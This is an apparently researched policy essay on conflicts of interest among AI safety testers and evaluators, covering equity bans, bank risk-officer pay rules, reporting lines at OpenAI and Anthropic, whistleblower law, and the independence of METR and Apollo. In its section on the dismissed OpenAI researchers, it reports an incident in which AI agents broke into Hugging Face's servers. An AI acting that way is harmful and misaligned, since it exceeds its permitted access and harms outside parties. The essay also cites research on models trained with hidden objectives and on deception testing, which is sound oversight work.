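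Under those terms, a tester with $10 million in vested shares could have sold $1 million on the first day. If the price stayed the same, the tester could sell another $3.5 million early next year but might have to keep the remaining $5.5 million until May. Waiting also carries a risk unrelated to safety. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that holders of all kinds will have become free to sell about 1.6 billion shares by 2 February, and that the extra supply could push the price down.

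Before the listing, Anthropic gave some employees occasional chances to sell shares. One employee believes that many used the proceeds to exercise more options rather than diversify, because the tax rules made this a good way to increase later donations.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share donation programme. Canelakes reports that the company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each share pledged by newer employees. According to an employee, the match covers up to half of an early employee's equity and a quarter of a later employee's. Staff have pledged an estimated $23 billion, which would bring about $53 billion in matching shares at $95 each.

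Pledging shares to charity reduces an employee's personal stake but can increase the total amount that depends on a safety finding. Suppose an employee with $10 million in equity pledges half of it. A three-to-one match adds $15 million, so charities can expect $20 million and the employee keeps $5 million. If a safety finding then cuts the share price by 20%, the employee loses $1 million instead of $2 million, but the charities lose $4 million. An employee who cares about those charities as much as about personal wealth has more reason to avoid the finding than before the pledge.

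### Existing limits on trustees and directors

Anthropic already applies a strict ownership ban to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee, Anthropic explained that trustees own no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time and service. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust's power over the board covers four of the seven directors.

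The ban apparently doesn't cover the whole board. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) lists directors other than the founders among the people whose shares became eligible for early sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, people with large stakes in the company can overrule the trustees, whom Anthropic chose because they have no stake in it.

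OpenAI adopted a looser limit in 2019, when it set up a company that could take investors' money. Only a minority of its nonprofit board could hold stakes in that company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. A similar rule would not work for testers, because almost any serious verdict they reach could affect the share price, whereas a director can sit out one vote and still do the rest of the job.

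OpenAI has since changed its structure, and its nonprofit foundation now owns 26% of the business. Stokel-Walker reports that many directors sit on the boards of both, but Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's. He therefore has no duty to the company's other shareholders, but the foundation's stake still gains value when the business does.

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, two early investors in Anthropic, have gone further. They moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit personally, according to a spokesperson cited in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). As with employees' pledges, the money for their causes presumably still depends on the share price until the nonprofit sells.

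### Scholl's proposal and Carlsmith's answer

Scholl argued that AI companies had made a very basic mistake by paying nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decided whether new models were safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the companies stopped building and releasing models, so almost everyone responsible for raising the alarm stood to lose a great deal of money by doing so. Paying those people in cash would avoid the problem.

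When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic working on Claude's character, Scholl asked why he felt comfortable accepting equity. Carlsmith agreed that equity created a real conflict of interest. He thought it could bias an employee's judgement, and that even an unbiased employee who held it could have interests that differed from the world's. He also saw some value in outsiders being able to tell that an employee held no equity.

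But Carlsmith was not willing to turn down so much money lightly. He could donate a large part of it, and he guessed that many people who share his concerns should be glad that some Anthropic employees had accepted equity. He also openly gave weight to his own interests, which included security, the freedom to fund his own projects and the means to help his family. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider if his role or the wider situation changed. He would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave the company or see its shares collapse.

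Keeping his living costs low should reduce the pressure on Carlsmith, since it is easier to risk money one doesn't need. But the plan relies on him to notice when the conflict has become too serious, and if equity biases how people read evidence, it could bias that decision too. His shares may also gain value as his influence grows, so selling them would be hardest when his decisions had the most effect.

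Carlsmith treated his own choice separately from the question of what companies should do. He was unsure which policy would be best, but he distinguished between replacing safety staff's equity with the same amount in cash and expecting them to give it up for nothing. The second policy would make safety jobs less attractive than jobs improving the models, especially to good researchers who care about both safety and money.

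### Who a ban would cover

A ban on equity should cover the employees who test models before release, grade the results, or write or review the safety report. Safety researchers who do none of this could keep their equity, just as junior auditors may own shares in companies they don't audit. The company would have to name the people covered, which would make clear who is responsible for each verdict.

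A strict boundary would make it harder to borrow staff from other teams. A biologist might be the best person to judge a dangerous answer, but would refuse to help even for a week if it meant selling all their equity. The company could exempt people who give a few hours of advice, as long as they don't grade results or approve the report.

The equity rule also needs to cover the testers' managers, because they decide which findings reach executives. Executives themselves are much harder to include. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but chief executive Sam Altman or his designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker could not tell from Anthropic's prospectus who makes the final decision there.

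Anthropic could not realistically buy out its seven founders. Their stakes were worth about $19.9 billion each at the offer price, or $139 billion in total, while Mowshowitz put the company's cash at $131 billion shortly before the listing. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the pledges are not legally binding. Until they sell or donate the shares, their wealth still depends on the share price.

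It would be more practical to let founders keep their shares and give someone without equity the power to stop a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has this power even over models that meet the company's safety thresholds. But the committee can use it well only if the testers and their managers report honestly.

### Unvested and locked-up shares

When someone becomes a tester, the company could convert each of their unvested share units into a fixed amount of cash, payable on the date the unit would have vested. If it cancelled their unvested equity instead, few people would volunteer. At a share price of $85, a tester with 12,000 units vesting evenly over three years would receive $340,000 a year. Averaging the price over several weeks would keep the amount from depending on a single day's price. For options, the company would pay the difference between the share price and the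 exercise price.

The converted pay would no longer depend on the share price, but the tester could still lose it if dismissed. The company could reduce that risk by promising to pay the full amount unless it dismissed the tester for serious misconduct.

Testers can't yet sell locked-up shares, so those shares need a temporary arrangement. The company could buy them if the lock-up agreement allows it, or assign the testers to work outside release decisions until they can sell. Most of Anthropic's staff will be free to sell by May, so reassignment would last only months.

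Even after the lock-up ends, insider trading law generally bars a tester who knows about a serious unpublished fault from selling shares, and testers learn about such faults before almost anyone else. American law lets employees sell anyway if they gave a broker fixed instructions for the sales while they knew nothing important that the public didn't. Ordinary employees must wait at least 30 days after giving the instructions before the first sale. New safety staff could set up such a plan before seeing any test results.

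### Other AI shares, family and former staff

Shares in a competing developer could bias a tester towards harshness, since the competitor might benefit if the tester's employer delayed a model. Shares in the companies that supply the employer's chips and computing power would usually bias the tester towards leniency. Banning staff from owning any of these shares directly would cost them little, because they could invest elsewhere.

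Index funds are harder to avoid than the employer's shares, but they matter much less. If a tester has $500,000 in a fund and the employer makes up 2% of it, a 20% fall in the employer's shares costs the tester $2,000. The same fall would cost someone holding $10 million in the employer's shares $2 million. If the finding also frightened investors about AI in general, and AI companies making up 40% of the fund fell by 5%, the tester would lose about $10,000. Scholl thought people who influence risk assessments should ideally sell AI-related investments in general, but he accepted that this was difficult and considered their own employers' shares a much bigger problem.

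The ban would have to cover spouses and dependants, since a tester could otherwise put the shares in a spouse's name. In many San Francisco couples, both partners work in AI, so some testers' spouses will receive equity from the same company. The auditor rules make an exception for equity that relatives receive as pay, but not for the family of anyone on the audit team. An AI company that followed the same rule would have to either ask the spouse to take cash instead or move the tester to other work.

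Safety staff could own shares again once they stop evaluating models. But a promise of future equity already gives a tester a stake in the company, so the company must not tell testers they will get a large grant if they move to the product team. Any later grant should be worth the same as a new recruit's, with nothing extra for gains the tester missed while ineligible to own shares.

### Alternatives to a full ban

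The table below assumes that a tester has a $300,000 salary and $10 million in vested shares, and that the tester's finding cuts the share price by 20%.

| Arrangement | Loss to the tester | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $2 million | Large stake in the verdict |
| Full ban | None | Large tax bills and lost future gains |
| Holdings capped at one year's salary | $60,000 | A small stake remains |
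| Equal quarterly sales over two years | $2 million at first, $1 million after a year | A reason to delay bad news |
| Blind trust | Up to $2 million until the trustee sells | The tester knows what went into it |
| Pay that depends on safe outcomes | None from shares | Nobody can measure the outcome soon enough |

A cap would remove 97% of safety staff's stake and still let them share a little in the company's success. But a limit of zero is easier for outsiders to understand, and it doesn't need recalculating when the share price moves.

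Scheduled sales are probably necessary for a while, since selling everything at once can be costly or impossible. They should be completed quickly, because a tester with $5.5 million in equity due for sale in May has a financial incentive to delay confirming a worrying result until June.

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the investments without telling the owner what they are. This suits people with varied portfolios, but it does little for someone whose trust began with only Anthropic shares, unless the trustee sells them promptly and tells the owner. US government officials with blind trusts must treat the original assets as a conflict of interest until the trustee reports selling them.

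Commenters on Scholl's proposal suggested two ways to reward good outcomes. One was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI safely made the world much better. This would give staff a stake in the long-term result, but someone would have to decide whether the condition had been met, possibly decades later. The other was to pay evaluators nothing until they were proved right, and then give them a huge prize. Another commenter replied that only people with other income could afford the job, and that evaluators without it would be vulnerable to anyone offering money. A prize only for correct alarms would also not reward a tester who correctly found a model safe.

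For a small group of testers and their managers, a full ban looks better than these alternatives, with scheduled sales to phase it in.

### What cash pay would cost

The commenter who gave the 2024 pay figures estimated that replacing equity with cash for 1,000 employees would cost about $600 million a year. Another commenter pointed out that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations. At two-thirds of annual pay of $800,000 to $900,000, equity was worth $533,000 to $600,000 per person, so replacing it for 100 evaluators would have cost $53 million to $60 million a year.

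Compensating existing staff would cost much more at Anthropic's current share price. If 100 evaluators each held the average $16 million in unvested units, converting those units at $83 would cost $1.6 billion. Spread over three years, that is about $540 million a year, roughly nine or ten times the 2024 estimate. The average may be misleading, though, because a few people could hold a large share of the units.

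Anthropic could afford it. The full $1.6 billion is a little over 1% of the cash the company held before the listing. The yearly payment is about 0.8% of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. New recruits would cost less, because the company would only have to match what their equity grants would have been worth on the grant date.

The extra cost is also smaller than the cash payment, because when a company gives an employee $500,000 of new shares, its other shareholders each own slightly less of the company. A listed company could instead sell those shares to investors and pay the employee with the proceeds. The extra cost is then whatever the company must add to persuade staff to give up possible gains. If it had to pay 20% more, that would be roughly $110 million a year for the 100 evaluators.

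Employees who had to sell vested shares could face large tax bills. US government officials who must sell investments because of a conflict of interest can often postpone capital gains tax by reinvesting in diversified funds or government bonds. AI company staff have no such right, so their employers might have to compensate them or give them more time to sell.

### Equity and the credibility of an alarm

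Equity makes a tester's alarm more believable, which is one objection to Scholl's proposal, but it also makes a verdict of "safe" less believable. A tester who gives up $2 million by reporting a danger presumably believes the danger is real, whereas a tester paid in cash loses nothing directly by reporting one. The figures below are invented, and in them 10% of models are dangerous.

| | Tester with equity | Tester paid in cash |
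|---|---|---|
| Raises an alarm about a dangerous model | 60% | 90% |
| Raises an alarm about a safe model | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 77% | 50% |
| Chance of danger after a "safe" verdict | 4% | 1% |

In this example, alarms from testers with equity are more reliable, but these testers approve four dangerous models in every 100, compared with one for testers paid in cash. The cash-paid testers raise more false alarms, each of which could cause an expensive delay. Paying in cash is worth the extra false alarms if a dangerous release does much more harm than a delay and the company can repeat the tests after an alarm.

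An evaluator with no stake in the company is probably more convincing to outsiders, who struggle to tell what is in a company's interest. Many of them already dismiss warnings about AI as advertising. Inside the company, owning shares may help, because an evaluator can tell colleagues that the finding will hurt the evaluator's shares as well as theirs.

A related objection is that colleagues will trust evaluators less if evaluators are paid differently. They may see the evaluators as a rival group and resist their findings. One reply was that a company should estimate a risk objectively and then take actions it had chosen in advance, so an evaluator's apparent loyalty should not matter. The objector agreed but did not expect AI companies to work that well, and still favoured paying risk evaluators in cash. The difference in pay would at least be less visible than a separate office or reporting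 line, since most colleagues don't know each other's exact holdings.

### Recruitment and donations

Cash pay might drive away recruits who expect the shares to rise. Anyone who took cash instead of Anthropic's early options would have missed an enormous gain. Gains of that size are much less likely at a company already worth more than $1 trillion, and some recruits would prefer money they can spend now. The risk of losing recruits is greater at a young company, which has less cash and whose shares could still multiply in value.

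Charities could also lose money. A group of 100 evaluators at Anthropic would account for about 2% of employees' pledges and matches, or $1.4 billion, if they had pledged in proportion to their numbers. If they donated cash instead and the company matched it, charities would lose only the shares' future growth and would be protected from a fall in their price.

### Bias that cash cannot remove

Another Anthropic employee, who has made a legally binding pledge to give half their equity to charity, thought equity had very little effect on their decisions. They could not recall thinking about it when arguing for something that would cost the company money. They believed friends and colleagues had far more influence on their views, and that even the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco mattered at least ten times as much as equity.

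The employee may be right about friends and colleagues, but not noticing a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there. The buyers' agents in the E-Settle experiment greatly underestimated how much their role had biased them. However, a flat fee did not remove the bias in that experiment, which supports the employee. A company that pays its testers in cash should therefore expect their conflict of interest to shrink but not disappear.

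The employee also pointed out that colleagues' equity would fund many of the causes the employee supports, so giving up their own shares would barely change how much those causes gained from Anthropic's success. A ban on ownership cannot remove this kind of stake, but the company could partly offset it by including some evaluators who don't share their colleagues' charitable plans.

### Catastrophes and the share price

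Owning shares can discourage safety staff from reporting a danger, even though a catastrophe would hurt shareholders too. Suppose a tester with $10 million in shares thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would wipe out the shares' value. The tester's expected loss from releasing the model is $100,000, while reporting the danger would cut the share price by 20% and cost the tester $2 million. Based on the value of the shares alone, the tester is better off reporting only if the chance of disaster is above 20%.

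Shares provide even less protection if the harm falls mainly on other people. A model that helped criminals attack hospitals might cause deaths around the world but do little lasting damage to its developer's share price.

If the disaster might also kill the tester, the tester has a much stronger selfish reason to be cautious, since most people would give up a lot to avoid a 1% chance of dying. But testers paid in cash have the same reason, and they don't stand to lose $2 million by speaking up.

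## Who sets safety staff's pay and who can dismiss them

Paying testers in cash instead of shares removes only part of the pressure to be lenient if the executive who wants to release a model also decides their bonuses and promotions and whether they keep their jobs. Banks had the same problem with research analysts, and AI companies could adapt the rules that banks follow.

### Adapting the analyst rules

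The analyst rules keep investment bankers out of analysts' pay reviews. To follow the same principle, an AI company would have to exclude anyone whose own results depend on a model's release, including product managers, sales staff, the researchers who built the model and usually the chief executive. That leaves few senior people who could set safety staff's pay. The head of safety could propose bonuses, and a committee of directors could approve them for everyone who writes or supervises a risk report. The committee would also need to set the head of safety's pay, because otherwise the chief executive could use it to put pressure on the head of safety.

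The company would not base safety staff's pay on launch dates or revenue. Unlike the analyst rules, the ban would also have to cover company-wide profit, since that can depend heavily on a single model. Suppose 40 testers share a bonus pool of $4 million. If the board fixes that sum in January, a launch delay in June costs them nothing. If the pool follows revenue and the delay cuts revenue by 15%, they each lose $15,000, even though nobody intended to punish them.

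Promotions are harder to protect than bonuses, because a promotion that never happens leaves no record. Testers may also hope to join a research or product team, and its leaders will remember who delayed their model. Executives can retaliate against the whole safety team by cutting its computing budget, which limits how many tests it can run. Directors should therefore approve that budget as well.

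Analysts must certify that their reports give their own views. The lead tester could sign a similar statement, adding that nobody outside the safety team had asked for a different conclusion, and testers who disagreed could attach a dissent. An executive who wanted a softer finding would then need someone to lie in writing. But a tester who had explained away worrying results and believed the explanation could sign honestly. If a false statement broke only company policy, the tester would also risk less than an analyst, who answers to the SEC.

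### Pay rules for control staff in banks

A bank's risk managers judge their own employer's business, so they resemble AI safety staff more closely than the bank's analysts do. They work in control functions, regulators' term for units such as risk, compliance and internal audit that check the units that earn money. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators set rules for the pay of staff in control functions.

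The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* in April 2009. One principle is that control staff should have real authority and that their pay should not depend on the business areas they oversee. Standards the board issued that September add that their pay must be good enough to attract qualified people and that their bonuses should depend mainly on how well the control function does its own job. A risk manager who blocks a trade should get the same bonus whether the trade would have made or lost money.

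European Union law makes these principles binding on banks. A board committee must directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers, and the EU's banking regulator says in its guidelines that control staff's pay should be mostly fixed. A bank cannot remove its head of risk without approval from the board members who supervise management. Britain kept the requirement for independent pay after leaving the EU, although it dropped the EU's cap on bankers' bonuses in 2023.

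AI companies should not copy the share requirement in these rules. The EU and Britain generally require senior risk-takers, including heads of control functions, to receive at least half of any large bonus in shares or similar instruments, so that they lose money if today's decisions cause losses later. Paying AI testers this way would give them back the financial stake in the company that cash pay removes.

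### Did stronger risk functions make banks safer?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score combined six measures, including whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days.

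Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk the next. Ellul and Yerramilli's 2010 working paper found a similar pattern for 2000 to 2008, after adjusting for how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. But this may be because cautious banks are more likely to hire strong risk managers and pay them well. The score also uses the level of a risk officer's pay as a sign of status, so the study cannot show whether it matters who sets that pay.

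The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, allowed a better test of cause and effect. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to add a risk committee or chief risk officer with banks that already had one, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it.

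Neither comparison showed that a risk committee or a chief risk officer made a bank safer. The first gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased risk. Risk fell substantially after the law passed, but apparently for other reasons. The sample had only 94 banks, few of them near either threshold, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It also provides little evidence about the very largest banks.

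These findings are compatible if risk managers reduce risk only when they have power. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, which found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008. They also cite Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a risk officer. Those researchers suggest this was moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly. It may also explain why advisers exaggerated in the coin-jar experiment. Executives at an AI company might feel freer to take risks because they have a safety team.

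### Reporting lines at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the chief executive decides on releases, and the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the chief executive, Sam Altman, originally sat on that committee. He left it in 2024. An agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025 confirmed the committee's power to halt releases. Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board this September and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

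The committee still depends on employees to tell it about a danger. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examined OpenAI's arrangements as of October 2024. The company's leadership appointed the advisory group after consulting the board, its membership changed every year, and nothing protected members from removal. If the Preparedness team, which tested for dangerous capabilities, found a risk, the advisory group could decide that it wasn't a real problem and recommend doing nothing. The directors therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees for the information they needed to oversee him.

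OpenAI split up its Preparedness team in August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts it as the third safety structure the company has dismantled, after the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. The article also reports that OpenAI disbanded a fourth, Mission Alignment, in February. It adds that OpenAI's head of safety was leaving as the company merged safety work into research.

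Calcalist, citing the Financial Times, reports that other teams have taken over the work of OpenAI's Preparedness team on cybersecurity and biological risks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the change would bring safety, research and model development closer together. This aim is reasonable, since testers need to know how a model works, but they can work beside the people building it without reporting to them. An executive who runs both research and safety is responsible for the model and also has power over the careers of the people judging it.

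Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its policy on catastrophic risks. Under the 2024 version of that policy, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder whose shareholding gives him about as large a conflict of interest as anyone in the company.

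### Independent agencies and internal audit

Caputo proposes protecting safety teams the way American law has protected independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for good cause, and the Fed pays its own costs from interest on the securities it holds. At OpenAI, the board would have to approve appointments to the Preparedness team and the advisory group, members would be protected from removal, and their pay would come from a fund that didn't depend on the company's growth.

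The largest developers could afford such a fund. Paying 100 people $850,000 a year for five years would cost $425 million, less than 0.5% of what Anthropic raised in its listing. Computing power for tests would cost extra.

Caputo accepts that independent teams would slow decisions and use resources that could go into useful products. Protection against removal could also keep a poor tester in the job, so the company would need to count incompetence as good cause for dismissal. A board also cannot protect safety staff if it loses its own power. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of them soon left the board.

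In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Jonas Schuett recommends that AI developers adopt internal audit, an ordinary part of corporate governance. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. Safety staff would still run the tests, and the auditors would check whether the tests were adequate and whether the findings reached the directors. Schuett suggests that the auditors could also receive whistleblowers' complaints. They could review pay too, by checking what happened to the bonuses and careers of testers whose findings had delayed a model.

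Schuett warns that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. Andersen's leaders overruled their own reviewers on Enron, so internal auditors at an AI company would need the right to take their objections directly to the board.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

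OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the company's statement in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons.

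The researchers published a joint letter on 8 October and gave their own explanations online. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

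They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model to the news site The Information. They feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving METR and other outside evaluators less access, and said colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can find a genuine breach of policy by an employee it already wanted to remove and ignore the same breach by someone else. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth without the evidence. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a similar dispute, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies.

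Pay rules would not have settled either dispute. A tester with a cash salary and a bonus approved by directors can still lose the job in one meeting. Keeping product executives out of the decision about Korbak would not have been enough either, since he said the head of safety told him he had lost the company's trust. If OpenAI feared a leak, it could have suspended the researchers' access immediately, then given them written reasons and let directors hear both sides before it dismissed anyone. The EU gives similar protection to a bank's head of risk, but AI companies would need to extend it to the testers.

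### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law that specifically protects AI safety staff. It covers employees who report a danger to someone in the company with authority to deal with it, to the state's attorney general or to a federal authority. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments limited the law to staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes most engineers but should include most of the people who write risk reports.

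In Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said that California protects reports to the government or inside the company, but not those to private third parties or the press. The law would therefore be unlikely to protect someone in Korbak's position, even if talking to the outside evaluator was part of the job. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups.

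Most U.S. states protect whistleblowers only when they report illegal conduct, but many dangerous decisions about AI are legal. New York also protects reports of serious dangers to the public. Since August, the EU has protected whistleblowers who report breaches of its AI Act.

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers, but some general laws can help. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor or a federal agency. Anthropic is now listed, so the Act could cover a tester there who reasonably believes that the company has misled investors about a model's risks. It would not cover a tester who reports a danger that the company has honestly disclosed. The Dodd-Frank Act can protect staff at unlisted companies who report a breach of securities law to the SEC.

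Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken the law. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 October that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress.

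Even a good law mostly helps testers after they have been dismissed. They may have to sue and show that their warning contributed to the dismissal, while the employer holds most of the evidence. Companies can also threaten people who have already left. When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Paying testers in cash would remove that kind of threat, because an employer can't easily take back money it has already paid.

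### What to reward

If directors can't base a tester's bonus on launches or revenue, they need another measure. Forecasts of catastrophe are very hard to score. Suppose a tester correctly estimates that each of ten models has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. There is still a 90% chance that none of them will, in which case a colleague who put the risk at zero will have the better record. A bonus for accurate disaster forecasts would therefore usually go to the colleague who underestimated the risk.

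Companies can score smaller predictions, such as whether outsiders will defeat a safeguard within 30 days of a model's release. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If safeguards of a certain kind fail 70% of the time, a tester who always forecasts a 70% chance of failure will average 0.21, while one who is overconfident in the safeguards and always forecasts 30% will average 0.37. After 20 independent predictions, the overconfident tester would have the better score only about 2% of the time.

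However, testers who make accurate small predictions may still not give an honest overall verdict. As with the analysts Lin and McNichols studied, bias may appear mainly in judgements that are hard to check, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. Testers might also choose easy questions to predict, so someone else should choose the questions.

The company could also have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests, much as engineering colleges rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat, and pay testers more if the results agreed. Another option is to plant faults and see who finds them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four teams discovered it, and the fourth had less access to the model. Planted faults show how well testers search when nothing is at stake for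 the company, but testers who suspect an exercise may search harder than usual.

Reviewers can judge the reasoning in a risk report without waiting for an outcome. They should check whether the tester tried hard enough to make the model misbehave and examined reassuring results as carefully as alarming ones. Reviewers would be more impartial if they held no equity and didn't know which model the report concerned, though hiding its identity from colleagues may be difficult. Testers might spend their time improving the paperwork if their bonuses depended too heavily on these reviews.

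A bonus for each fault found would be worse, because it would reward exaggeration. Every measure has weaknesses, so AI companies would do better to follow the European guidelines for bank control staff and pay testers mostly in fixed salary. A tester with a salary of $500,000 and a maximum bonus of $25,000 would have little financial reason to manipulate the scores. Directors could still use the scores to decide who needs training and who should lead the next evaluation.

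## Independence rules for outside evaluators of AI models

Outside evaluators don't rely on a developer's executives for bonuses or promotions, so they need different protections than safety staff do. Their conflicts of interest come from fees, shareholdings, hopes of future work and the need for access to models before release. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about the field's independence as Anthropic and OpenAI were giving outside evaluators more work. Evaluators have mostly had to write their own rules, and METR and Apollo Research disagree about whether to charge the companies they evaluate.

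### METR and Apollo Research

METR is funded by donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. Its policy used to be less strict. In an earlier forum post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR can now afford the stricter rule. Its *Updates* reports roughly $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

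METR accepts free access to developers' models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw that access. METR could replace some of it by paying to use public models, but nobody sells access to unreleased ones.

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, thinks evaluators should be paid for their work. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the organisation generally charges a fair market rate, at least until the field develops other ways to fund evaluations.

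| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | None | Market rate |
| Pay that depends on the result | None, as it charges no fee | Refused |
| Other grants or investments from developers | None accepted | Refused from any developer it evaluates or expects to |
| Staff with a financial interest | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Excluded from that evaluation |

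Apollo refuses pay tied to results, which removes the most obvious problem with fees, but a flat fee still gives an evaluator a reason to want repeat business. Suppose an evaluator charges four developers $2 million a year each. If one leaves after a harsh report, the evaluator loses a quarter of its income.

Apollo's rule on financial interests is stricter than disclosure, though it may miss shares in competitors, which could bias an evaluator towards harshness.

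METR's policy protects it better from commercial pressure. The policy would be hard for the whole field to copy, because donors would have to pay for every evaluation of every developer for as long as the companies keep releasing models.

### Proposed rules for AI auditors

In December 2025, METR and seven other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which then published a standard, AEF-1. The standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. It also covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, what it included, and how far the developer limited access and publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites AEF-1 in support of letting evaluators choose their own methods and barring pay that depends on results.

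Those last disclosures are more useful than a statement that only says a conflict exists. A reader who learns that the developer could block publication knows that favourable reports were more likely to appear. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and its authors cannot punish an evaluator or developer who ignores it.

Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a fuller system that borrows heavily from financial auditing. Brundage used to lead OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. His many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo, which could gain work if auditing became compulsory.

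| | US rules for financial auditors | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the client | Banned for all covered persons | Banned for lead auditors, disclosed by everyone else |
| Revenue from one client | No fixed limit in the SEC's rule | No material dependence, threshold undecided |
| Consulting for the client | Ten kinds of service banned | Strict separation from audit work |
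| Moving to or from the client | One-year gap before senior finance jobs | Gaps in both directions, length undecided |
| Oversight | PCAOB | A similar nonprofit body |

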